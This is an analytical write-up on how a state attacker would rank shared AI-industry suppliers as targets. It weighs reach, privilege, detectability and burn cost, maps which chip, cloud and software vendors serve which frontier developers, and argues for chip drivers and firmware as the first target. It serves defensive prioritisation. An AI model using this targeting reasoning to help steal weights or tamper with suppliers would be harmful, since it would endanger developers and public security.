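# How a state attacker would rank shared AI infrastructure dependencies as targets

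## What a state attacker wants and how its targets can be compared

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. All of them depend on outside suppliers. Most buy chips from a handful of vendors, rent machines from cloud providers and build their software on code that outsiders maintain. When several developers rely on the same product or service from one supplier, they have a shared dependency, and an attacker who breaks into that supplier may be able to reach all of them. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victim through a supplier's product, update or access to the victim's systems.

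Governments have long spied on foreign industries and sometimes sabotaged them, and many now care about the AI industry. Nobody appears to have published a ranking of which shared dependencies a state would attack first. Defenders need at least a rough one, because no company can harden every supplier relationship at once. Building it requires considering what the state wants, how capable it is, and what makes one target more attractive to it than another.

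### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the policy research organisation RAND, treats them as the main prize because they cost so much to produce and so little to use. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief also escapes the monitoring and usage limits that the developer puts on paying customers. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are counted.

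The size of the weights gives them some natural protection. RAND puts a frontier model in the terabytes, and it is hard to move a file that large out of a building or data centre without someone noticing the traffic. Few people need to read the whole file, so access can also be restricted.

Unlike model weights, a research finding such as a new training method may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, and it exists in documents, chat messages and people's heads as well as on servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which compounds to nearly a threefold gain each year. A stolen method doesn't give the thief a working model immediately, as stolen weights do, but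 it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a model more useful. An adversary that had this technique before it was published would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models.

That advantage depends on having the chips, data and engineers to use it. A state with a strong AI industry therefore has reason to want the research at least as much as the weights. A state without one gets more from the weights, or from selling the research to someone who can use it.

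### Five kinds of dependency

It helps to follow a training job from the keyboard down to the chip.

Developer services include online services that host code, build and test it, or watch for errors once it runs. They hold source code and often also the passwords and access tokens that automated jobs use to log in to other systems, so they can be more important than their modest role suggests.

Most of the code the engineer uses comes from open-source packages and frameworks, which anyone may read, copy and reuse. A prominent example is PyTorch, a framework many researchers use to define and train neural networks. A framework depends on smaller packages, which depend on others, so a developer can end up running code from hundreds of projects without consciously choosing them.

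The engineer, or a program acting for the engineer, then requests machines for the job through a cloud control plane. This is the set of systems that a cloud provider and its customers use to create, configure and grant access to machines and data. An intruder with enough authority there may not have to break into any particular machine, because the control plane can provide a disk or a login as a routine operation.

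On each machine, the work reaches the AI chips through a driver, the software that lets the operating system use a piece of hardware. Chip vendors write the drivers for their own products. Part of a typical chip driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it faces very few restrictions.

Firmware is software stored in a hardware component, and it sits beneath the operating system. Server boards, network cards, storage drives and AI chips all have it. Firmware starts running before the operating system does and usually stays in place when an administrator wipes the machine and reinstalls everything above it.

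These five classes overlap. Some drivers are open source, one chip vendor may supply both a driver and the firmware under it, and a cloud provider's control plane runs on servers that have firmware. But an attacker ranking targets is choosing whom to compromise first, and the classes still differ in that respect.

All five fit within the 38 attack routes that RAND collected and sorted into nine categories. The supply-chain category covers services and equipment that an organisation uses, code that it builds into its own, and vendors who hold its information. Deliberate tampering with machine-learning software appears separately, among the AI-specific routes. RAND asked experts how feasible each route was for attackers of different strength. They mostly agreed about ordinary digital break-ins, but their answers on supply-chain attacks varied a great deal. Across all routes, they agreed less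 about states than about criminals. Expert opinion is therefore least settled on a state working through a supplier, which is the case that matters here.

### Three aims

A state could want three different things from a frontier developer. It could steal weights or research. It could sabotage training or operations, for instance by corrupting training data or shutting down machines. Or it could gain secret access and keep it for later use.

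Theft and sabotage correspond to a standard division in computer security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets. This means that outsiders cannot read the assets, nobody can tamper with them, and they work when the developer needs them. Theft breaks confidentiality, and sabotage breaks integrity or availability. The standard expects states to want both, since a government that cannot acquire a rival's capability may settle for denying it to the rival. Quiet access has no separate category in this scheme. It makes any of the other aims possible later, and a government may seek it well before deciding what to do with it.

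An attacker's aim affects which dependencies it finds attractive. An attacker stealing model weights needs a component that can read them and a way to get terabytes out, but discovery does it much less harm once it has secured the copy. A saboteur needs to be able to alter the system it targets. Crude sabotage is obvious, which may be acceptable in a crisis, but subtle sabotage of a training run has to stay hidden until the model is finished and perhaps long after. An attacker that wants quiet access cares most about keeping it through software updates, staff changes and hardware replacements. An attacker may not know in advance which of these it will want, and a foothold gained for one can serve another.

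### How strong the attacker is

State attackers range from small teams guessing passwords to programmes that run for years. RAND sorts cyber operations into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and each includes the abilities of those below it.

| Category | RAND's description | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
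| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion |

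The categories grade operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence service can run many OC4 operations and reserve OC5 for the few targets it wants most. RAND says that even the most advanced states mount OC5 operations infrequently. It pairs each category with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection needed to withstand an operation of that strength.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws its engineers from AI developers, data-centre firms and government security, proposes defences against attackers in the top category. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for the group, describe operations comparable to those of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They work for years with budgets of up to $1 billion, state infrastructure and access that took decades to develop. The proposed defences begin with cutting the developer's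 most sensitive network off from the outside world.

A billion dollars is a lot for even a government to spend on a single operation. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on all its cyber operations, apparently in a year. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. OC5 is best read as an upper bound that only a few states could reach, and not often. For most purposes OC4 is the more realistic opponent, and OC5 is relevant only if a government decides that a particular model matters more than nearly anything else.

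RAND also warns about the common practice of estimating what a break-in would cost from scratch, such as $500,000 for a way into a popular web browser. A state keeps tools, people and access ready and reuses them, so its next operation may cost it little money. It can stand to lose a good deal more if it is caught.

### Four criteria for comparing targets

Four criteria capture most of what such an attacker would weigh.

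Reach is the number of frontier developers that a compromised dependency would expose. Other things being equal, a dependency that many developers share is a more useful target than one that only a single developer uses.

Privilege is what the compromised component can read, change or control on the victim's systems. It can range from limited access at the edge of those systems to broad access that includes their most protected parts.

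Detectability is how likely somebody is to discover the attack within a given time. A homeowner notices a broken window the next morning but may never notice that someone has copied a key. Investigators call the period between an intruder's entry and its discovery "dwell time", and it tends to be long when detectability is low.

Burn cost is what an attacker loses if it is found out, including exploits, stolen keys, false identities and existing access. It would be foolish to use these on a minor target if discovery would make them useless against a more important one later. The most valuable thing a state can lose this way is often a zero-day, a software flaw that the supplier does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Once the supplier fixes the flaw, every other operation that relied on it suffers too.

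High reach and privilege make a component more attractive to an attacker, while high detectability and burn cost make it less attractive. These four factors can't simply be added up, because a component with almost no privilege is a poor target however many developers use it, unless it gives access to a better one. Reach can also work against the attacker. If a tampered product goes out to thousands of customers, any of them might spot the tampering, so an attacker may choose selective activation, which means infecting many systems through the supplier but going further on only a chosen few. A state that wants one particular company's weights gains nothing by reaching four others, and doing so increases the chance of detection.

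US Army manuals for special operations set out a method for choosing targets to attack, called CARVER, in which planners score each candidate on six factors and compare the totals. Criticality is how much the target matters to the enemy's system. Accessibility is how easily the attackers can get to it, and vulnerability is whether they have the means to damage it. Recuperability is how long the enemy would need to repair or replace it. Effect covers the wider consequences, including those for civilians, and recognisability is how easily the attackers can identify the target in the dark or in bad weather.

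Reach and privilege together cover roughly what criticality measures and part of what effect measures. The other four factors have no direct counterpart among the criteria above. Leaving out recognisability matters little, since the big suppliers to AI developers are well known. Leaving out recuperability matters for sabotage, because an attacker gains much less from disrupting a training run that restarts within a day than from one that loses months. It hardly matters for theft, because nobody can make a stolen secret secret again. The serious omissions are accessibility and vulnerability. A supplier could look ideal on reach, privilege and detectability and still be so well defended that a sensible attacker would choose another target. Burn cost captures only some of this difficulty, because hard targets tend to require rarer tools, so anyone ranking suppliers on the four criteria must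 separately assess how hard each one is to get into.

CARVER in turn has no factor for whether the attacker stays hidden or loses its tools. Unlike a team that blows up a bridge, an intelligence service inside a supplier hopes the target never learns of the attack.

### What is publicly known about states and AI developers

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked by other means and could not be recalled. Its references suggest these were a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. No foreign intelligence service is known to have been behind either leak.

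It is debatable how reassuring the absence of known thefts should be. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such groups last for years before anyone finds them. If so, a theft in 2025 could easily still be unknown. But the same reasoning would apply whenever no thefts are known, and it doesn't help estimate how many occurred or which route the attackers took.

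The evidence from 2026 is stronger for attackers' interest in AI targets than for their success against them. In September, Google's threat intelligence group reported that state espionage groups and extortion gangs had increasingly gone after proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The clearest state case is a Chinese group that Google tracks as UNC6508, which sought out AI research at academic, medical and military research institutions in North America, none of them a frontier developer. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google also suspects the group of finding a new use for cloud environments it had already broken into, by running AI models there on the victims' computing power.

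The same Google report does cover model theft. In the cases that Infosecurity Magazine describes, extortion gangs took models, prompts and source code from companies in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and media, then threatened to publish them. Calcalist's summary of the report also attributes such thefts to state-aligned groups. The victims include companies that use AI as well as those that make it. No theft of a frontier developer's weights by a state has been confirmed.

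The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) studied the technology sector as a whole from April 2025 to March 2026 and attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions to groups linked to China. A single North Korean group accounted for 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations, in which a person works directly inside the victim's systems. The two percentages count different things and can't be added together. The North Korean motive was mainly money, much of it from operatives who take remote jobs under false identities. On AI specifically, CrowdStrike infers from China's goal of technological self-sufficiency that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target". The inference is sensible, but in the headline of its press release for the same study, CrowdStrike (2026) states as fact that China "Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", which it had not documented.

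CrowdStrike says that the China-linked groups also seek the kind of access to technology companies' customers that can enable supply-chain compromise. Some of the intrusions into technology companies may therefore have been meant to reach those companies' customers.

States and the companies they favour can also get a model's abilities without a break-in, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had been distilling American frontier models since at least late 2024. The agencies estimated that this involved billions of tokens over millions of requests, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware. China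 rejected similar allegations from the White House in April, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). If the agencies are right, a state gains less from stealing weights, because its own industry already has part of the benefit for the price of some subscriptions and proxy accounts. Distillation doesn't help a state that wants to sabotage a rival, or to obtain unpublished research or a model the developer has not released.

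*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed both developers at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale. Level three is meant to stop criminal syndicates but not governments. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. But in an August risk report, Anthropic had put state attackers who use new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them. If developers' defences are at about level three, a government might well skip the suppliers and attack a developer directly.

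## Which suppliers the leading AI developers share

If a state attacks through a supplier, the number of developers it can expose depends on which developers buy from that supplier and what they buy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are a reasonable sample of frontier developers outside China. They have disclosed a good deal about their chips and clouds, partly because the contracts are so large that investors need to hear about them, but much less about the software their engineers use.

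The simplest way to measure a supplier's reach is to count the developers that use its product. A developer counts if it uses the product, even slightly, to train models, to serve them (run finished models for customers) or in the office systems where its staff write and store code.

### Chips

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, comes closest to supplying every leading AI developer. OpenAI (2026) said in March that its training fleet and most of its serving ran on NVIDIA's graphics processors, or GPUs. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on NVIDIA GPUs and has continued to buy them. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and Tom's Hardware names NVIDIA and AMD among SpaceX's GPU suppliers.

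Google is the exception because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and its Gemini 2.5 technical report (2025) describes training those models on TPUs. Google also rents NVIDIA GPUs to cloud customers, and some DeepMind researchers may well use them, but that is a guess. A conservative count is therefore that four of the five developers share NVIDIA as a supplier.

AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, may be catching up in the number of leading developers it supplies. OpenAI signed an agreement in October 2025 for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, with deliveries due to begin in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. (The industry measures these contracts by the electricity the chips will draw.) In July 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to buy up to 2 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Meta has also announced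 a large AMD purchase. Including xAI, AMD would supply four of the developers, as many as NVIDIA, although much of the equipment may not be running yet.

Fewer developers use the cloud companies' own chips. Google and Anthropic use Google's TPUs. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips, and OpenAI has committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon describes the OpenAI capacity as supporting products for business customers, so it probably involves more serving than training. OpenAI's arrangement with the chip company Cerebras is narrower and covers only serving. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems to make its models respond faster.

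### Clouds

In March OpenAI listed five cloud partners: Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services (AWS), CoreWeave and Google Cloud. It said it had expanded beyond a small number of core providers over the previous 15 months, so a count from early 2025 would have been out of date. Citing Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company buys mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In April Anthropic called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner.

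AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud therefore each have at least two of the five developers as outside customers. Google DeepMind counts only loosely as a third developer relying on Google Cloud, because Google trains its models on internal systems that differ from those its cloud customers use. An intruder who breached the customer-facing control plane would not automatically have access to DeepMind's systems.

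Meta runs most of its work in its own data centres and rents extra capacity. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, disclosed in September 2025 that Meta had ordered up to $14.2 billion of computing from it. CoreWeave also supplies OpenAI, so it serves two of the five developers, the same number as the far larger AWS.

xAI is harder to classify, because it is both a developer and part of a supplier. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for its own listing, describes the Colossus and Colossus II data centres as sites that the company owns and operates. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing through 2029. One agreement gives it all the capacity of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. An intruder in SpaceX's data-centre management systems might thus find a way towards two competing developers. It is unclear from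 public statements how SpaceX and Anthropic divide the job of administering those machines, and a good deal depends on that.

An attack on a big cloud provider could come to affect less of the leading developers' work. Around the end of September, Anthropic began signing leases for what it calls Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will provide the buildings and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. A developer that moves work into such sites relies less on a big cloud's control plane, but if it uses the same chips, it still depends on the same drivers and chip firmware.

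### Frameworks and code hosting

Two frameworks, PyTorch and JAX, dominate large-scale training. PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to an independent foundation, and JAX comes from Google. OpenAI said in 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch. Google has described training Gemini with JAX, and xAI said in 2023 that it had built its training software on JAX. Anthropic's choice is less clear from public statements.

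We can be reasonably confident that at least two developers use each framework, and the true numbers are probably higher. Large research organisations rarely use only one, if only because their staff want to run other people's published code. But several of these statements are years old, and none shows whether a developer runs the public version or a private copy that it has modified and checks before updating.

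All five developers publish code on GitHub, a hosting service owned by Microsoft. But Google and Meta have long kept most of their private code in systems they built themselves, and the public GitHub pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't show where those companies store their training code.

### The count by class

No one appears to have published such a count. The numbers below are based on the announcements above and general knowledge of the industry. They include developers that have signed contracts as well as those already using the product.

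| Class | Supplier or product | Developers reached, out of five | How sure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip drivers and chip firmware | NVIDIA | 4, possibly 5 | High for four | Training and serving |
| Chip drivers and chip firmware | AMD | 4 | Medium, since some deliveries have barely begun | Mostly unstated |
| Chip drivers and chip firmware | Google TPU | 2 | High | Training and serving |
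| Chip drivers and chip firmware | Amazon Trainium | 2 | High | Training and serving at Anthropic, apparently serving at OpenAI |
| Cloud control planes | AWS, Microsoft | 2 each | High for the contracts, low for what runs where | Training and serving |
| Cloud control planes | Google Cloud | 2, or 3 with Google itself | As above | Training and serving |
| Open-source packages | Linux and Python | 5 | High, though by inference | Training, serving and office systems |
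| Open-source packages | PyTorch | At least 2 | Low, probably an undercount | Mainly training |
| Open-source packages | JAX | At least 2 | Low, probably an undercount | Mainly training |
| Developer services | GitHub | 5 for public code, unknown for private code | High for public code | Office systems, and perhaps the systems that build software |
| Server firmware | Several suppliers | Unknown | No basis for a count | Training and serving |

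Basic open-source software ranks first if targets are judged only by how many AI developers use them. Nearly all large AI clusters run Linux, an open-source operating system, and nearly all AI researchers write in the programming language Python. This is near-certain even though companies don't announce it. But Linux and Python have unusually many maintainers for open-source projects, and it is unknown how many developers use most other basic open-source packages.

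NVIDIA's software ranks next among the products used directly in training and serving. No single cloud provider ranks as high. The cloud as a category reaches all five developers, since each has some system for allocating machines, but an attacker has to break into a particular provider and then gains access only to that provider's customers.

GitHub's score is the least informative. A five for public code could mean that an intruder gets close to every developer's training software or sees some documentation early.

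### Why market share is a poor guide

A supplier's market share can be a badly misleading measure of how much the industry depends on it, although analysts often use it that way, because it doesn't show how many developers the supplier serves. If five developers own equal numbers of chips and one vendor made 60% of the total, that vendor might have supplied all the chips for three developers and none for the other two, or 60% of the chips for each of the five. A vendor with a 10% share could serve anywhere from one developer to all five.

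More generally, if *n* developers are of equal size and a vendor has a share *s* of their chips, its reach is at least *n* × *s* developers, rounded up, and at most *n*. The range is widest when the share is small, so market share is least informative about small suppliers, which people are most inclined to ignore. Published market figures are even less informative because they also include chips sold to other buyers, such as banks and universities.

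Even a small share of a developer's serving capacity matters, because the developer has to load a model's weights onto the chips that run it. A large model may occupy many chips, but together they hold a complete copy. A vendor that provides only 5% of the capacity may therefore have its driver running on machines that contain the whole model. But a vendor whose chips do no training has no direct way to corrupt a training run, however much serving they do.

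Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, NVIDIA and AMD chips across several clouds, and Forlini reports that this reduces its dependence on any single supplier. That is surely right for outages, shortages and price rises, because work can move elsewhere, so Anthropic is harder to shut down. But diversification may make theft easier, because each kind of chip that serves Claude brings another vendor's driver close to the weights, and a thief needs to exploit only one of those drivers.

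Counting clouds instead of measuring shares can mislead, because different clouds often contain the same chips. OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion with AWS on a deal that supplies hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs, which already made up its training fleet, so the deal added a cloud provider but did not remove the dependence on NVIDIA. Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 had much the same effect. Conversely, two customers of one cloud may use different chips. OpenAI's March list includes Google Cloud among its clouds but not TPUs among its chips, whereas Anthropic uses TPUs heavily.

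Another problem with contract values is that much of the money is for equipment that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom starts to come online only in 2027. Another $125 billion to $150 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments start between 2028 and 2031. Terafab, SpaceX's plan to make chips with Tesla and Intel, had no agreed timetable or budget when SpaceX filed its prospectus. An attacker choosing targets today gains nothing from a chip that will arrive in three years, although a patient one might start targeting its supplier early.

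Short-term purchasing can also hide dependencies. SpaceX says in its filing that it has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and buys all its GPUs one order at a time from "a small number of qualified suppliers". A company that buys this way gives outsiders fewer announcements to count, and it could change its mix of chips without telling anyone.

### The suppliers behind the suppliers

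The count so far covers direct dependencies, which are products the developer chose. An indirect dependency is a supplier's supplier, or one further back, and the developer may never have heard of it.

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured how quickly dependencies accumulate in open-source software. They listed the tasks involved in building and running an AI system, from collecting data to serving the model, and asked a language model to suggest open-source projects for each one. They kept only the 48 projects that a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, showed were used in production.

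Those 48 projects declare 4,664 packages as dependencies. Tracing those packages' own dependencies leads to 11,508 packages. The projects, which engineers chose deliberately, contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages behind them add another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

The 48 projects in the study form a plausible complete system, but not any particular company's. A real developer would use some of them, replace others with its own code and add more that nobody outside knows about. Many packages also do minor jobs on machines that never hold weights. The figure of 11,508 is therefore not a count of the ways into a frontier developer. The study does show that a developer who reviews only the software it chose is reviewing roughly a fifth of the code it runs.

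The total also undercounts some classes more than others, which skews comparisons between them. Cesarano and Monperrus counted what package managers (the tools that download and install packages) can trace. Those tools don't record that a program needs a GPU driver once it starts, so drivers are missing from the dependency graph. For projects in C and C++, the researchers counted only direct dependencies, and much of the software closest to the chip is written in those languages. The study is therefore good evidence of the reach of open-source packages but provides very little evidence about chip drivers. Someone who ranked targets from its graph alone would leave out NVIDIA's most privileged software.

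More than half of the directly chosen code, 51 million lines, is in what Cesarano and Monperrus call the cross-cutting substrate, which is general-purpose software for packaging, building, scheduling and monitoring programs. Little of it is specific to AI, but data collection, training and serving all rely on it. They argue that a compromise there can affect every stage at once. Their example is LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting programs to AI models. Early in 2026, attackers compromised a component that the project used to build its releases, then used it to publish a tampered version. Carefully checking LiteLLM's own code would not have revealed the weakness, which was in that component.

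Chip vendors also supply software that runs above their drivers. Engineers commonly package a program and everything it needs into a container image, a file that runs the same way on any suitable machine. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, ready-made images from NVIDIA are often the starting point for both training and serving. When NVIDIA updates such an image, the change can spread to every program that a developer later builds on it. NVIDIA also writes the library that lets thousands of its GPUs exchange results during training. It therefore reaches four developers through several products, and an attacker would not need the driver to exploit that reach.

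Hardware has indirect dependencies too, and developers that try to avoid one shared supplier can end up sharing another. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* notes that Broadcom co-designs Google's TPUs. Broadcom is also working with OpenAI on OpenAI's own chip, under a plan that covers 10 gigawatts and uses Broadcom's networking equipment to connect the racks. Broadcom is therefore involved in the alternatives to NVIDIA at three of the five developers, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Further up the supply chain, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips for NVIDIA, AMD and Google, so all five developers depend on it.

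These dependencies are important in a blockade or an earthquake, but it is less clear that they are equally important for espionage. A company that designs or manufactures a chip doesn't normally send software updates to it after delivery, so an attacker who compromised that company would have to alter a product before it shipped and wait for it to arrive. Counting shared companies wrongly gives this kind of dependency the same weight as dependence on a driver that is updated several times a year.

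Indirect dependencies are hardest to count in firmware. A server contains a small separate computer that lets administrators switch the machine on, check its temperature and reinstall its software remotely. Server makers often license the firmware for this computer from specialist companies, while several large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, have backed a shared open-source version. Two competing clouds could therefore run much of the same firmware code. They may also both use Linux to run customers' machines. A developer that splits its work between them has two control planes but may still depend on one operating system and one family of management firmware.

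### Chinese developers

The count is different for developers in China, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the public evidence is less complete. US export controls restrict which NVIDIA chips they can buy. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA GPUs made for the Chinese market, so it still depended on NVIDIA despite the controls. But Chinese companies also use domestic chips, especially Huawei's Ascend line, which has its own drivers and firmware. Alibaba also designs AI chips.

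The leading AI developers share cloud providers less than they share other suppliers. Chinese developers can rent from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and other domestic providers, and Alibaba is both an AI developer and one of the country's largest cloud providers. A compromise of AWS or Microsoft's cloud might expose two of the five Western developers and few or none of the leading Chinese ones. A compromise of Huawei's chip software would probably expose leading Chinese developers and few or none of the Western ones.

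Open-source software crosses the border much more easily. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish PyTorch code on GitHub, and they depend on Linux and Python as much as anyone. If the sample included China's leading developers, the reach of open-source packages would therefore rise the most in absolute terms, NVIDIA's would rise somewhat less, and the American clouds' would hardly change. A Chinese agency that tampered with a popular framework would also put its own country's companies at risk, unless it used selective activation to spare them.

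### What outsiders cannot see

Public statements rarely show more than who has signed a contract. OpenAI's list of five clouds doesn't show which of them hold the weights of its unreleased models. OpenAI could keep those weights with one provider and use the other four for ordinary customer traffic, which would make those four much less important to a thief than the list suggests.

Outsiders also don't know how quickly each company installs a supplier's updates. One company might install a new driver or package the day it appears, while another might keep its own copies, test each update for weeks and reject most of them. Both would count as using that supplier, but the slower company would allow more time for somebody else to discover tampering before installing the update. In rented data centres, it is often unclear whether the developer or the cloud provider installs the drivers, and so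 whose caution matters.

The developers themselves may not know all of their dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a container image may combine several earlier images, each with its own packages, with no single list of the contents. They also note that companies have commercial and legal reasons not to publish how they build their models. A developer might learn only after an incident that it had been running the affected component.

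A capable state would probably know more than the public does. Job advertisements, conference talks and conversations with former employees reveal which products a company uses. Suppliers also know a good deal about their customers. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. An intruder inside one of those companies might learn the same things and use them to work out which other suppliers were worth attacking.

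## The case for chip-vendor drivers and firmware as the first target

The number of customers a supplier has indicates how many developers it could expose, but not how much an intruder could do to each of them. If privilege matters most, chip vendors look like the best targets. Their drivers and firmware run on the machines where developers train and serve models, with more privilege than almost anything else there, and mostly below the level where security teams look for intruders. NVIDIA's drivers and firmware also reach at least four of the five developers.

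Encryption is another reason to target drivers and firmware. A developer can encrypt weights on disk and in transit, so that a thief who copies the file gets nothing useful. But chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and Thiergart and colleagues note that this makes the computing cores attractive to attackers. Someone who controls the driver or the chip's firmware can reach the weights once they are decrypted.

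The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, comes fairly close to this view. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts, lists hardware supply-chain attacks, meaning tampering with equipment before it is installed, among the state techniques that defenders neglect. But a neglected technique isn't necessarily a likely one, and IAPS doesn't rank drivers or firmware against other suppliers' products.

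An attacker can alter a chip vendor's driver or firmware before it ships (a supply-chain compromise), find a flaw in the genuine product, or steal source code that makes flaws easier to find. A flaw usually helps only someone who can already log in to the machine or run a program on it, whereas customers install a tampered update themselves during maintenance. Nearly all the public evidence about AI hardware concerns flaws. It is good evidence of how valuable control of drivers and firmware is, but weak evidence of how easily a state could take over a vendor's releases.

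### From the application down to the chip

A model runs inside an ordinary application. The operating system restricts the application to its own share of memory and to the files and devices it has permission to use.

The application usually runs in a container, which hides the rest of the machine from it. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so the separation between them is only as good as that kernel and the tools that set up the containers.

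The kernel decides which program gets which memory, files and devices, and the chip driver runs inside it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026), a University of Toronto study of NVIDIA GPUs, explains that the driver allocates the GPU's memory, sets up the tables that determine which parts each program can use, and manages the flow of commands and data. Ordinary programs can see only the GPU memory that the driver assigns to them, so an attacker who controls the driver can gain access to all of it.

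Cloud providers often add a hypervisor, software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. The hypervisor controls the physical memory and other hardware beneath those kernels. Some customers rent whole servers without a hypervisor, but the layers below it remain.

Each server has a small computer for remote administration, called a baseboard management controller. It has its own operating system and network address, as TechSpot explains, and works even when the server is off. The controller doesn't depend on the kernel or the hypervisor, but it can change how both start.

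The last layer is the firmware in individual devices. On an NVIDIA GPU, a small embedded processor runs firmware that sets up the chip and manages its resources, while separate circuits enforce the memory limits the driver sets.

| Layer | What an attacker there can read | What it can change | Whether it survives a reinstallation of the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Its own memory and files, including the weights if it runs the model | Its own data and results | No |
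| Container | Whatever the applications inside it can read | Software inside the container | No |
| Kernel and driver | All memory and files on that operating system, and normally the chip's memory | Any program, including monitoring software | No, unless the administrator installs a tampered copy again |
| Hypervisor | The memory of every virtual machine on the server, unless the hardware encrypts it | Each virtual machine's disks, settings and devices | Yes, if the administrator reinstalls only the virtual machine |
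| Management controller | The server's console, and potentially its main memory | Power, startup settings and other firmware | Yes |
| Device firmware | Data that the device stores or handles, if the data isn't encrypted | The same data, and how the device behaves | Usually |

A deeper layer doesn't always give an attacker more useful access. A disk's firmware, for example, has no authority over the GPU. The application that runs a model has to read its weights, so a tampered framework inside that application could read them too, without touching the kernel. This considerably weakens the case for drivers if the attacker only wants one model. A deeper position does, however, let the attacker read other programs' data, interfere with monitoring software and, in the case of firmware, remain after a cleanup.

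Reinstallation is also less effective against a compromised supplier than the table might suggest. An administrator who wipes a machine will normally reinstall the same vendor's driver. If the attacker has tampered with the vendor's release, each reinstallation can put the tampered driver back on the machine until someone discovers the tampering at the vendor.

Whether compromised firmware survives a reinstallation depends on where the component stores its code. Management controllers and disks store their own. Much of the firmware for the embedded processor on NVIDIA's GPUs instead comes in the driver package, and the driver loads it each time the machine starts, so it doesn't survive a reinstallation by itself. But one NVIDIA update can therefore deliver both driver and firmware, which makes the two classes less separate for NVIDIA than for most server parts.

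### Drivers: few vendors and many updates

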